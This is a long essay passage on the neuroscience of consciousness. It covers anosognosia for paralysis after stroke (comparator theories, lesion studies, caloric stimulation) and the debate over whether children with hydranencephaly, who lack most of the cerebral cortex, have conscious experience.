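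Doctors often measure anosognosia on a scale devised by the neurologist Edoardo Bisiach. Patients score 0 if they mention the paralysis when asked a general question about their health, and 1 if they mention it only when asked about the limb. They score 2 if they admit it only after a doctor shows them that the limb doesn't move, and 3 if they don't admit it even then. Researchers usually count only scores of 2 and 3 as anosognosia.

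Vocat, Staub and colleagues, in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, found anosognosia by this standard in 32 per cent of 50 patients about three days after a right-hemisphere stroke that weakened the left arm. After a week, 18 per cent of 44 patients had it, and after six months, one of 19 did. Only 14 people took part all three times, so the exact rate of recovery is uncertain, but the condition clearly tends to fade.

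### Denial and neglect

Many of these patients also have neglect, which means they ignore one side of space, usually the left. They may eat only the food on the right half of a plate. One plausible explanation for their unawareness is that they overlook the paralysed arm in the same way.

People with neglect generally acknowledge something on their left once someone draws their attention to it. But Vocat and colleagues point out that most people with both neglect and anosognosia go on denying their weakness even when an examiner holds the weak arm up on their right. Either condition can also occur alone. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, a 2025 review, reports visual neglect in about half of patients with anosognosia.

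Neglect may make the paralysis harder to discover. Vocat and colleagues found that patients with more severe neglect tended to have more severe anosognosia. In the first few days after the stroke, anosognosia was even more strongly linked to a loss of proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are.

### From an intention to a mismatch

The comparator account explains anosognosia as a failure in the system that checks movements. When a healthy person raises her left arm, it works roughly like this:

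1. She forms an intention, and the motor areas of her brain prepare a command for the muscles.
2. The brain uses a copy of this command to predict how the movement will feel and look.
3. The command reaches the muscles, the arm rises, and her senses send back feedback.
4. A comparator checks the feedback against the prediction. A large enough mismatch produces an error signal, and she becomes aware that something has gone wrong.

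On this account, her awareness of moving comes mainly from the prediction in step 2. *Modulation of Motor Awareness* describes a supporting experiment in which a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex delayed people's hand movements but had little effect on when they thought they had moved.

Suppose a stroke has paralysed the arm. The woman intends to raise it, and her brain predicts that it will rise. The command never reaches the muscles, so the arm stays in her lap. If her comparator works, it detects the mismatch and she realises she can't move. If the comparator is damaged, it misses the mismatch, and she is sure her arm went up.

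The same system could fail in other ways. The neurologist Kenneth Heilman proposed that patients never form the intention to move, so they expect no movement and the comparator has no mismatch to detect. The psychologist Chris Frith and his colleagues thought that patients form the intention but lack the feedback that would show the limb did not move. Berti's group thinks the comparator itself fails.

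Heilman's version explains why a patient might not notice the paralysis, but not why she would say she had just moved. The evidence that Jenkinson and Fotopoulou review also suggests that patients usually still form intentions to move. When Berti's group asked a patient with anosognosia to reach with her paralysed arm, a neck muscle on that side tensed as it would in a healthy person. In another study, eight patients with anosognosia said how they would grip a handle with the paralysed hand. About 80 per cent of their answers matched the grip they used with the other hand, allowing for the reversal of left and right. Ten patients who knew they were paralysed did no better.

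### Where the damage is

If a damaged comparator causes anosognosia, patients who deny their paralysis should have damage that other paralysed patients lack. Berti, Bottini and colleagues (*Shared Cortical Anatomy for Motor Awareness and Motor Control*, 2005) looked for such damage in people paralysed on the left side. According to Blakeslee, 12 of the 30 patients had neglect only, 17 had neglect and denial, and one had denial only.

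Denial was associated with damage to areas that plan and carry out movements, particularly premotor areas 6 and 44, and to the cortex that receives sensations from the body. The supplementary motor area, which is active when people imagine moving, tended to be less affected. The comparator account predicts this pattern, because the patients could still produce a sense of moving but had lost tissue that might have checked it.

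Berti and colleagues concluded that the network that controls movement may also monitor it. *The neurological implications of metacognition*, a 2026 review, argues nearly the opposite, that self-monitoring works independently of the systems for action. Its evidence is that patients can plan a movement without noticing that it failed. But one part of a network can still plan movements when the part that monitors them is damaged, so this evidence doesn't count against Berti's conclusion.

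A bigger weakness is that only one patient had denial without neglect. That patient's brain damage did overlap with the areas the group comparison had identified, but *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness* mentions a rival study that instead emphasised the posterior insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex.

### The hand that stayed still

Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008) tested the account more directly in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*. They studied four paralysed patients with anosognosia and four without, using a realistic rubber hand that the patients took for their own left hand. Sometimes the patient tried to move the hand, sometimes they expected an experimenter to move it, and sometimes nobody was supposed to move it. The patient then said whether the hand had moved.

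In the most important trials, the rubber hand stayed still. Patients with anosognosia were more likely to say it had moved if they had tried to move it themselves. When they had expected the experimenter to move it, they could see and admit that it hadn't moved. Patients without anosognosia didn't claim the hand had moved, whatever they had intended.

Neglect can't explain this result, because the hand was in the same place each time. Eight people is a very small sample, but the comparison is well designed, since the patients saw the same still hand and differed only in what they had intended or expected.

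Emotion may well play some part in the denial. Admitting one's own failure may be more painful than admitting an experimenter's, so the patients could have been protecting themselves from bad news. One patient said after she recovered that she had kept hoping she could move. But defensiveness doesn't explain why people whose paralysis comes from damaged nerves outside the brain almost never deny it, although their news is just as bad.

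### Three systems within one hemisphere

A faulty comparator can explain why a patient thinks she moved her arm a moment ago. It explains less well why she still believes the arm works after days in hospital, several falls and repeated explanations from her doctors. She must also be failing to learn from this other evidence.

Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, studied scans of 174 people with right-hemisphere strokes and a paralysed left arm. Ninety-five scored 2 or 3 on Bisiach's scale and 79 scored 0. A computer program used the position of each stroke to estimate which bundles of nerve fibres it had probably disconnected. The researchers adjusted for age, stroke size, neglect and memory.

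Anosognosia was associated with disconnection in three systems:

- a premotor loop, which helps to plan and monitor movements
- the limbic system, which is involved in memory and emotion
- the ventral attention network, which helps people notice what is important

Disconnection of the fibres predicted anosognosia better than direct damage to grey matter did, and the two together predicted it best. No single system was enough to explain the condition.

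Pacella and colleagues suggest that to know her arm is paralysed, a person has to detect the failed movement, recognise that it matters and revise her beliefs about herself. This is plausible, but the study shows only where the damage was, and the functions assigned to the three systems come from other research. The program also estimated the disconnections from the strokes' positions rather than measuring them directly.

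This result gives some support to the idea that consciousness is a relation between brain parts, because awareness of the paralysis seems to depend on several parts working together. But the fibres involved all run within the right hemisphere. The study found no significant role for any other fibres, including those that join the two hemispheres.

### Ramachandran's general and the cold water

Ramachandran gave the relation between the hemispheres a much larger role. In *Anosognosia in parietal lobe syndrome* (1995), he proposed that the left hemisphere, much like Gazzaniga's interpreter, preserves a consistent story and smooths over small anomalies. When an anomaly is too big, an interaction with the right hemisphere forces a "paradigm shift".

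Shreeve reports Ramachandran's analogy of a general planning an attack. If a scout says that the enemy is slightly stronger than expected, the general can ignore the report. If the scout says that the enemy has nuclear weapons, the general needs a new plan. Ramachandran thought that a right-hemisphere stroke disables the "anomaly detector" that would force this kind of change, so patients go on believing that they are not paralysed.

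He offered patients a choice between a one-handed task, such as stacking blocks, and a two-handed task with a larger prize, such as tying a bow. They chose the two-handed task on 17 of 18 trials and showed no frustration when they kept failing. He took this as evidence that they had no hidden knowledge of the paralysis.

Ramachandran also poured cold water into Mrs. M.'s left ear, as Bisiach's group had already done with another patient. The water stimulates the balance system, which sends signals to the cortex. Mrs. M. then said that the arm was her own and that it had been paralysed for several days. Some hours later she denied the paralysis again and did not remember admitting it. Her brain had evidently stored some record of the paralysis, even though that record normally had no effect on what she said.

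Ramachandran proposes that the water reactivated the anomaly detector. Berti's group suggests that it briefly reactivated what remained of the motor comparator, because the insula and premotor cortex receive signals from the balance system. The recovery fits both explanations, so it shows that the brain can briefly regain awareness of the paralysis, but not which mechanism restores it.

The rubber-hand experiment is more useful for choosing between them. If the patients had lost a general anomaly detector, they should also have failed to notice when the experimenter did not move the hand. Ramachandran could reply that this surprise was small enough for the left hemisphere to handle without the detector. He would have more trouble explaining patients who admit that a leg is paralysed but deny that an arm is. Both paralyses are equally bad news, so a general detector should catch both or neither.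 Separate comparators for separate limbs would explain these patients more easily.

### Telling the left hemisphere about the arm

In 1965, the neurologist Norman Geschwind proposed a simpler explanation, that the left hemisphere denies the paralysis because it is cut off from information about the left arm. Adair (1997), in *Anosognosia*, tested this during right-sided Wada tests on 32 patients by giving the left hemisphere explicit information about the weak arm. Nineteen remained unaware of the weakness. Among those who discovered it, trying to move the arm seemed to matter more than looking at it. If the left hemisphere had lacked only information, seeing the arm should have been enough to reveal the weakness.

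Anosognosia after left-hemisphere strokes is also a problem for theories that place the only anomaly detector in the right hemisphere. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025) reviewed 25 studies and found the condition in roughly 12 to 15 per cent of the patients who could be tested. The true figure may be higher, because the studies excluded 145 of 640 patients, mostly for language problems. In one study, an interview detected anosognosia in 10 per cent of patients with left-hemisphere damage, while a picture-based test detected it in 40 per cent.

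Wada tests also suggest that the hemispheres differ in degree. In an early study, all eight patients remembered the weakness caused by anaesthetising the left hemisphere, but none remembered the weakness caused by anaesthetising the right. Later studies found a smaller gap. In one, 94 per cent of patients were unaware of their weakness after anaesthesia of the right hemisphere and 86 per cent after anaesthesia of the left.

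The hemispheres have probably swapped roles in some patients who develop anosognosia after left-hemisphere damage, and a defender of Ramachandran could say that this explains such cases. *Remission of anosognosia for right hemiplegia and neglect after caloric vestibular stimulation* describes an ambidextrous patient with left-hemisphere damage whose awareness improved dramatically after the ear treatment. But Simioni and colleagues cite a study in which 95 per cent of patients with left-hemisphere damage were right-handed, whether or not they had anosognosia. This makes reversal less convincing as a general explanation, though it doesn't rule it out, because handedness is only a rough guide to how a brain is organised.

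### What the patients are still aware of

Mrs. M. was conscious throughout, so her case is evidence only that comparison is needed to be aware of a particular fact about oneself, not that it is needed to have any experience at all.

The loss of awareness can be narrow. In the study by Vocat and colleagues, patients often overestimated what they could do with the left hand or both hands, but none overestimated the right hand. They also guessed fairly accurately how many words they could produce in a language test.

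Patients can even be aware of one fact about an arm while unaware of another. *Anosognosia and asomatognosia during intracarotid amobarbital inactivation* (Meador, Loring and colleagues, 2000) reports that 88 per cent of 62 patients were unaware of their paralysis while the hemisphere not responsible for language was anaesthetised. The researchers asked the last 32 patients further questions. Twenty-three thought both arms were in the air, yet about a third of the 32 pointed correctly to the paralysed arm on the table.

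Patients can sometimes learn about their paralysis in another way. Some who say they can walk normally answer more accurately when a doctor asks how well the doctor could walk in the patient's condition. One woman with severe anosognosia watched a video of herself failing to move her arm, and her awareness returned immediately and permanently. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (2025) reports that video feedback has also helped other patients, as have exercises that confront them with their errors. Patients watching a video aren't trying to move, so their brains make no new prediction that could override what they see. The motor comparator seems to be one of several sources of knowledge about the paralysis.

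If the comparator account is right, some patients feel an arm rise when it hasn't moved, an experience that a working comparator would have corrected. This fits poorly with Gray's hypothesis that the contents of consciousness are the outputs of a comparator, because the feeling would come from an unchecked prediction. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, since Gray's comparator is in a different part of the brain.

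It is also unclear how often patients feel the movement. About a quarter of the patients whom Vocat and colleagues saw in the first few days after the stroke reported illusions of movement, but these were only weakly related to anosognosia. The relationship was clearer after a week. Some patients may feel the arm go up, while others may just assume that it still works.

Higher-order theories are harder to test with these patients, because the theories concern awareness of one's own mental states, and paralysis is a state of the body. A woman who wrongly believes that her arm is rising may still be aware of her intention to raise it. Under a higher-order theory, that awareness could be enough to make the intention conscious.

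## Children born with almost no cerebral cortex

Children with hydranencephaly lack most of the cerebral cortex, where most researchers think experience arises. They rarely learn to speak, so unlike stroke patients who deny their paralysis, they usually can't tell a doctor what they experience. If they are conscious, the interactions that experience requires can take place below the cortex.

Hydranencephaly affects fewer than one in 10,000 newborns, according to *Hydranencephaly in a Newborn*. Usually a blockage in both carotid arteries cuts off the blood supply to most of the cortex before birth, often in the second trimester. The tissue dies, the body reabsorbs it, and fluid fills the space inside a normally shaped skull. The brainstem, cerebellum, thalamus and basal ganglia typically survive. These children therefore have a brainstem but almost no cortex, which is nearly the reverse of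 a hemisphere after hemispherotomy, where the cortex remains but gets no input from the brainstem.

The loss is seldom complete. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker (2007) writes that arteries at the back of the brain often keep some cortex alive in the occipital lobes, at the base of the temporal lobes and along the midline. The amount left varies from child to child, so nobody can judge a case without a scan. Doctors also have to rule out severe hydrocephalus, in which fluid squashes the cortex but doesn't replace it. Even a good scan shows only that tissue is there. The tissue may have lost its connections to the thalamus, and autopsies sometimes show that it was scarred or malformed.

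### Four children examined at home

In 1994, an American task force listed hydranencephaly as an example of the vegetative state. The neurologist Alan Shewmon and his colleagues Holmes and Byrne challenged this in *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (1999). They assessed four children at home, among people who had bonded with them, and judged all four to be conscious.

*A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness* (Coppola, 2023) reports that the children Shewmon's team saw told toys apart and played with them, had musical preferences, and grew anxious around strangers. The team also reported a basic form of empathy and a sense that objects continue to exist when out of sight. Neurologists had predicted with certainty that these children would remain in a vegetative state. Shewmon's team thought such predictions could be self-fulfilling, because a child whom everyone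 expects to be unresponsive may get little of the stimulation that any child needs to develop.

Merker then joined an internet group for parents and carers, read more than 26,000 of their emails, and spent a week with five of the families. He filmed four hours of the children's behaviour. They smiled, laughed, fussed and cried at appropriate moments, and a familiar adult could build up a game until a child went from smiling to giggling and then to great excitement. Some kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or used switches to turn on toys.

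### What 108 caregivers reported

Barb Aleman, who founded the group, surveyed its members between March 2006 and May 2007. *Consciousness without cortex* (Aleman and Merker, 2014) reports the answers of 108 caregivers to 106 questions about behaviour. About 90 of them answered a typical question.

| Question about the child | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Feels pain | 96% |
| Can hear | 93% |
| Knows the immediate family | 91% |
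| Smiles | 89% |
| Recognises certain voices | 88% |
| Understands any specific words | 34% |
| Can see | 31% (another 39% said "sometimes") |
| Can make choices | 27% |
| Has ever turned to, touched or rubbed a part that hurt | 9% |

Aleman and Merker had at least fair confidence in an answer only if three-quarters of the caregivers agreed on it. They combined these answers into a description of a typical child, who recognizes familiar people by their voices, reacts emotionally to what happens, and shows little initiative. They didn't apply the rule strictly, since the description also includes responding to one's own name, which only 66 per cent of caregivers had reported.

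They conclude that this behaviour is incompatible with a vegetative state. That seems right if most of the reports are accurate, because doctors define the vegetative state by the absence of such behaviour. But it doesn't settle whether the children feel anything.

### Merker's selection triangle

Merker thinks these children are conscious, because he locates the basic mechanisms of consciousness in the upper brainstem. He uses that term for the area from the roof of the midbrain to the hypothalamus and the regions around it.

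Suppose a hungry rabbit notices clover on its left and a fox on its right. Whether it should attend to the clover or the fox depends on how hungry it is and how close the fox has come. What it should do also depends on the state of its body, such as whether it is already running and how much energy it has left. The rabbit's brain could choose a target, choose an action and rank its needs separately, but it will choose better if each of these decisions can influence the other two. Merker calls this three-way dependence the "selection triangle".

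The brain has to weigh very different things against each other, such as the position of an image on the retina, the angle of a joint and a shortage of food, which have no common unit. Merker proposes that it does this by simulating the body inside a model of the surrounding world. The two models share spatial coordinates, and the animal's needs bias what the simulated body does. In his view, this simulation is what we experience. We take the model world for the real one and the model body for our own, and we feel the needs as moods, urges and emotions. The point from which we perceive everything, which seems to lie just behind the bridge of the nose, is the origin of the coordinates.

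Merker thinks the superior colliculus is well placed to do this. It contains maps of what an animal sees, hears and touches, stacked so that the same direction in space lines up in each. Its deeper layers also receive signals about needs from the hypothalamus and about actions from the basal ganglia. The cortex sends signals to the colliculus too. No nerve that moves a muscle starts above the midbrain, so everything the cortex contributes to behaviour has to pass through a narrow stretch of brainstem. Merker therefore sees the cortex as a source of rich content for a system that evolved long before it.

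He uses breathing to explain why some things become conscious. We normally breathe without noticing, but if something blocks the airway, we feel panic. The level of gases in the blood is then relevant to what we should do next, so it has to enter the simulation.

This is a relational theory that places the relation below the cortex. Neither a map of the world nor a need is conscious by itself. The theory also resembles the comparison claim, since it holds that consciousness depends on weighing targets, actions and needs against each other. But unlike higher-order theorists, Merker doesn't think an animal has to be aware that it is seeing in order to see consciously. Like Gray's comparator, such a system could presumably work without feeling anything, and giving its simulation a viewpoint doesn't explain why occupying that viewpoint feels like something.

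### Awake and responsive without experience

*Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?* (2007), a commentary on Merker's article, accepts that the midbrain is crucial for being awake but argues that experience seems to need the thalamus and cortex. On this view, a child may turn towards her mother's voice and smile while experiencing nothing. Smiling and crying could be reflexes, and recognising a voice might take only simple learning.

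Merker's defenders can point out that doctors accept much weaker evidence of consciousness in adults. An adult who follows a moving object with their eyes may count as minimally conscious, and it seems unfair to demand more of a child because of her scan. This is a good argument about diagnosis but a less convincing one about experience, because doctors learned what these signs mean mostly from patients who have a cortex, some of whom recovered and could describe what they had experienced. The same sign may mean something else in a brain built so differently.

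Aleman and Merker also appeal to absence seizures, in which a person briefly goes blank. Sixty per cent of caregivers said their child had such spells, and most of those found it easy to tell when the child was "back". Aleman and Merker argue that the child must be returning to consciousness. But the caregivers saw responsiveness stop and start again, and the dispute is about whether experience accompanies that responsiveness.

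The Brains Blog's *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* suggests looking for phases of sleep like REM, when people often have vivid dreams. But the brainstem generates much of REM sleep, so a child could show its outward signs without dreaming.

### Whether the remaining cortex does the work

All four children Shewmon described had small remnants of cortex, which might be enough for simple experiences. Merker replies that the children's senses don't match the cortex they have left. They generally hear well and see poorly, even though the auditory cortex rarely survives and part of the visual cortex often does.

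This shows that the children can respond to sound without auditory cortex. The remnants of cortex could still be useful, because the condition often damages the optic nerves, and a child with that damage would see poorly even if her visual cortex worked. The children could also hear with the brainstem but feel with what is left along the midline.

A conscious child with no cortex at all would answer this objection. Coppola describes a three-year-old girl whose scans showed none. *Hydranencephaly* (Pavone, Praticò and colleagues, 2014) almost certainly reports the same patient. Clinicians told Coppola that the girl recognised her mother's voice, laughed, cried and played with some intention. These impressions were informal, and a scan can miss a little tissue. There is better evidence that the cortex was missing in a girl whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper described in 1926. A detailed examination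 after her death found nothing above the thalamus, and even the thalamus had not been working. She had smiled as other children do, but a smile is much weaker evidence of experience than play is. Researchers recorded simple learning in another child, whose autopsy found no neocortex, but her doctors considered her vegetative. The richest behaviour comes from children who had some cortex left or had no autopsy.

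### Parents as witnesses

Parents have obvious reasons to see a smile as joy, but Aleman and Merker argue that the caregivers often gave answers they would not have wanted to give. For example, 74 per cent said their child did not give hugs or kisses. The caregivers also correctly identified sight as the weaker sense.

These answers make it unlikely that the caregivers simply claimed as much as they could, but a parent who honestly reports that their child has never hugged them can still be mistaken about what the child's smile means. The families also volunteered through a support group, and 29 of the children had died before the survey, so some answers came from memory.

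Tests by outsiders would help. *Residual visual function after loss of both cerebral hemispheres in infancy* reports one set, which suggests the midbrain can support some vision, but only within about 5 degrees of the centre of gaze. One child responded to a moving face or a striped drum there but not to a moving spot of light. This fits the caregivers' impression that many of the children see "sometimes". Researchers could easily design a similar test of recognition by filming each child with a parent and with a stranger, then asking people who can't see or hear the adult to guess which one it was. The tests would have to take place at home, since many caregivers said their child withdraws from strangers, and one described a girl who acts as if she is asleep.

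### Adults and animals without a cortex

Adults with massive damage to the cortex in both hemispheres typically end up in a vegetative state. This suggests that consciousness depends on the cortex, at least in a brain that developed with one. Merker replies that such damage also disrupts the brainstem, which normally receives many signals from the cortex.

An experiment on cats shows that an ability lost after damage to the cortex was not necessarily a function of the cortex. When researchers removed the visual areas of one hemisphere, the cats seemed blind on the opposite side. The researchers then destroyed the superior colliculus on the undamaged side, and the cats began turning towards moving objects in the "blind" area again. The first operation had upset the balance between the two colliculi, and the second partly restored it. But the cats still couldn't recognise patterns, and nobody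 has brought an adult out of a vegetative state in a comparable way.

Another explanation is that a brainstem that never had a cortex above it takes over some of the cortex's usual work. Coppola doubts that this explains everything, because animals that lose their cortex as adults also keep a surprising range of behaviour. Rats and cats still show fear and anger, and some seek human company, though signs of joy mostly disappear. Primates seem to fare worse. Of seven monkeys that survived more than a day after an operation reported in 1914, only one recovered substantially. It moved around its cage and called much as a healthy monkey would, but its face was almost expressionless.

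*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* argues that the cortex is necessary for human experience and that Merker's case fails under experimental scrutiny. One difficulty, which Merker himself notes, is that monkeys with damage to the superior colliculus can still move their eyes to a target, although they explore less and are hard to distract. He compares the brain to a well-organised army that can keep fighting without its commander. That is possible, but if an animal can act purposefully without the colliculus, a child's purposeful behaviour is not strong evidence that the colliculus is producing experience.

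### The revival of subcortical theories

More researchers now take seriously the theories that trace consciousness to the deep brain, according to Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*, which quotes the neuropsychologist Mark Solms. Coppola's review adds evidence from other patients. Electrical stimulation deep in the brain can produce sudden depression or extreme pleasure, whereas stimulating the areas of cortex that integrate information rarely changes what people report. Damage to the brainstem can end experience altogether, as can the small thalamic injuries that Koch describes. Coppola concludes that the structures below the cortex, together with a body and an environment, are enough for behaviour that suggests basic experiences.

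We would also expect the effects of the stimulation and injuries if the brainstem only switched the cortex on, so the children remain crucial to the argument. There is very little new evidence about them. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, for example, quotes at length Merker's account of his week with the families. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* calls hydranencephaly a "cold case" that theorists have neglected. It describes an argument by a researcher named Smith that these children have experience without access, in Block's sense, because they respond differently to caregivers and strangers but lack the cortex thought to support access. Smith allows that they may have a simpler, emotional kind of access. That seems likely, since a child who is calmed by one person and not by another is somehow using information about who is there.

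### The civil servant with a thin layer of brain

Popular accounts sometimes mention these children alongside adults who seem to manage with hardly any brain. In 2007, the neurologist Lionel Feuillet and his colleagues described a 44-year-old French civil servant, a married father of two, who went to hospital with slight weakness in his left leg. Doctors had put in a tube to drain fluid from his brain when he was a baby and removed it when he was 14. The Register (2007) reports that scans showed massively enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled chambers inside the brain, surrounded by little more than a thin sheet of tissue.

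This man was undoubtedly conscious, but he had a cortex. In hydrocephalus, fluid builds up inside the brain and pushes the tissue outwards against the skull. If this happens slowly, the cortex can stretch and thin while many of its neurons and connections keep working. A healthy cortex is only a few millimetres thick, so a thin sheet lining the skull may contain a large part of it. Feuillet told New Scientist that the brain looked 50 to 75 per cent smaller than normal, but his team had judged this by eye. We could not infer how many neurons the man had lost even from an accurate measurement of volume.

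The same caution applies to a mathematics student whom the paediatrician John Lorber made famous around 1980 as having "virtually no brain". According to *Discrepancy between cerebral structure and cognitive functioning* (2017), he had an IQ of 130 and, apart from needing glasses, perfect vision, although scans seemed to show no visual cortex. It is much more likely that the scans missed a flattened or displaced visual cortex than that he read mathematics without one. These men's cases show how well a distorted cortex can work, but they are not evidence about whether someone can be conscious without a cortex.

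### If the children are conscious

If children with hydranencephaly have experiences, and their remaining cortex doesn't produce them, then some forms of experience don't require interactions between cortical areas, or between the hemispheres, which these children barely have. Workspace theory would be wrong about at least some simple experiences, since these children lack the long-distance network it relies on. Any higher-order theory that requires a monitor in the prefrontal cortex would be wrong about them too. Integrated information theory could adapt more easily, because nothing in its mathematics requires a cortex, but its supporters would have to accept that a brainstem can be conscious.

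Even if the brainstem alone produces experience in these children, consciousness could still be a relation between brain parts, because the parts of the brainstem interact with one another. The brainstem also might not produce experience by itself in an ordinary adult, whose brain developed with a cortex and may have come to depend on it.

Doctors have to treat these children before anyone has settled whether they can feel pain. Merker reports that some doctors are surprised when parents ask for pain relief or an anaesthetic for a crying child during an invasive procedure. Withholding it makes sense only if the doctor is confident that the child feels nothing, which the evidence doesn't justify.
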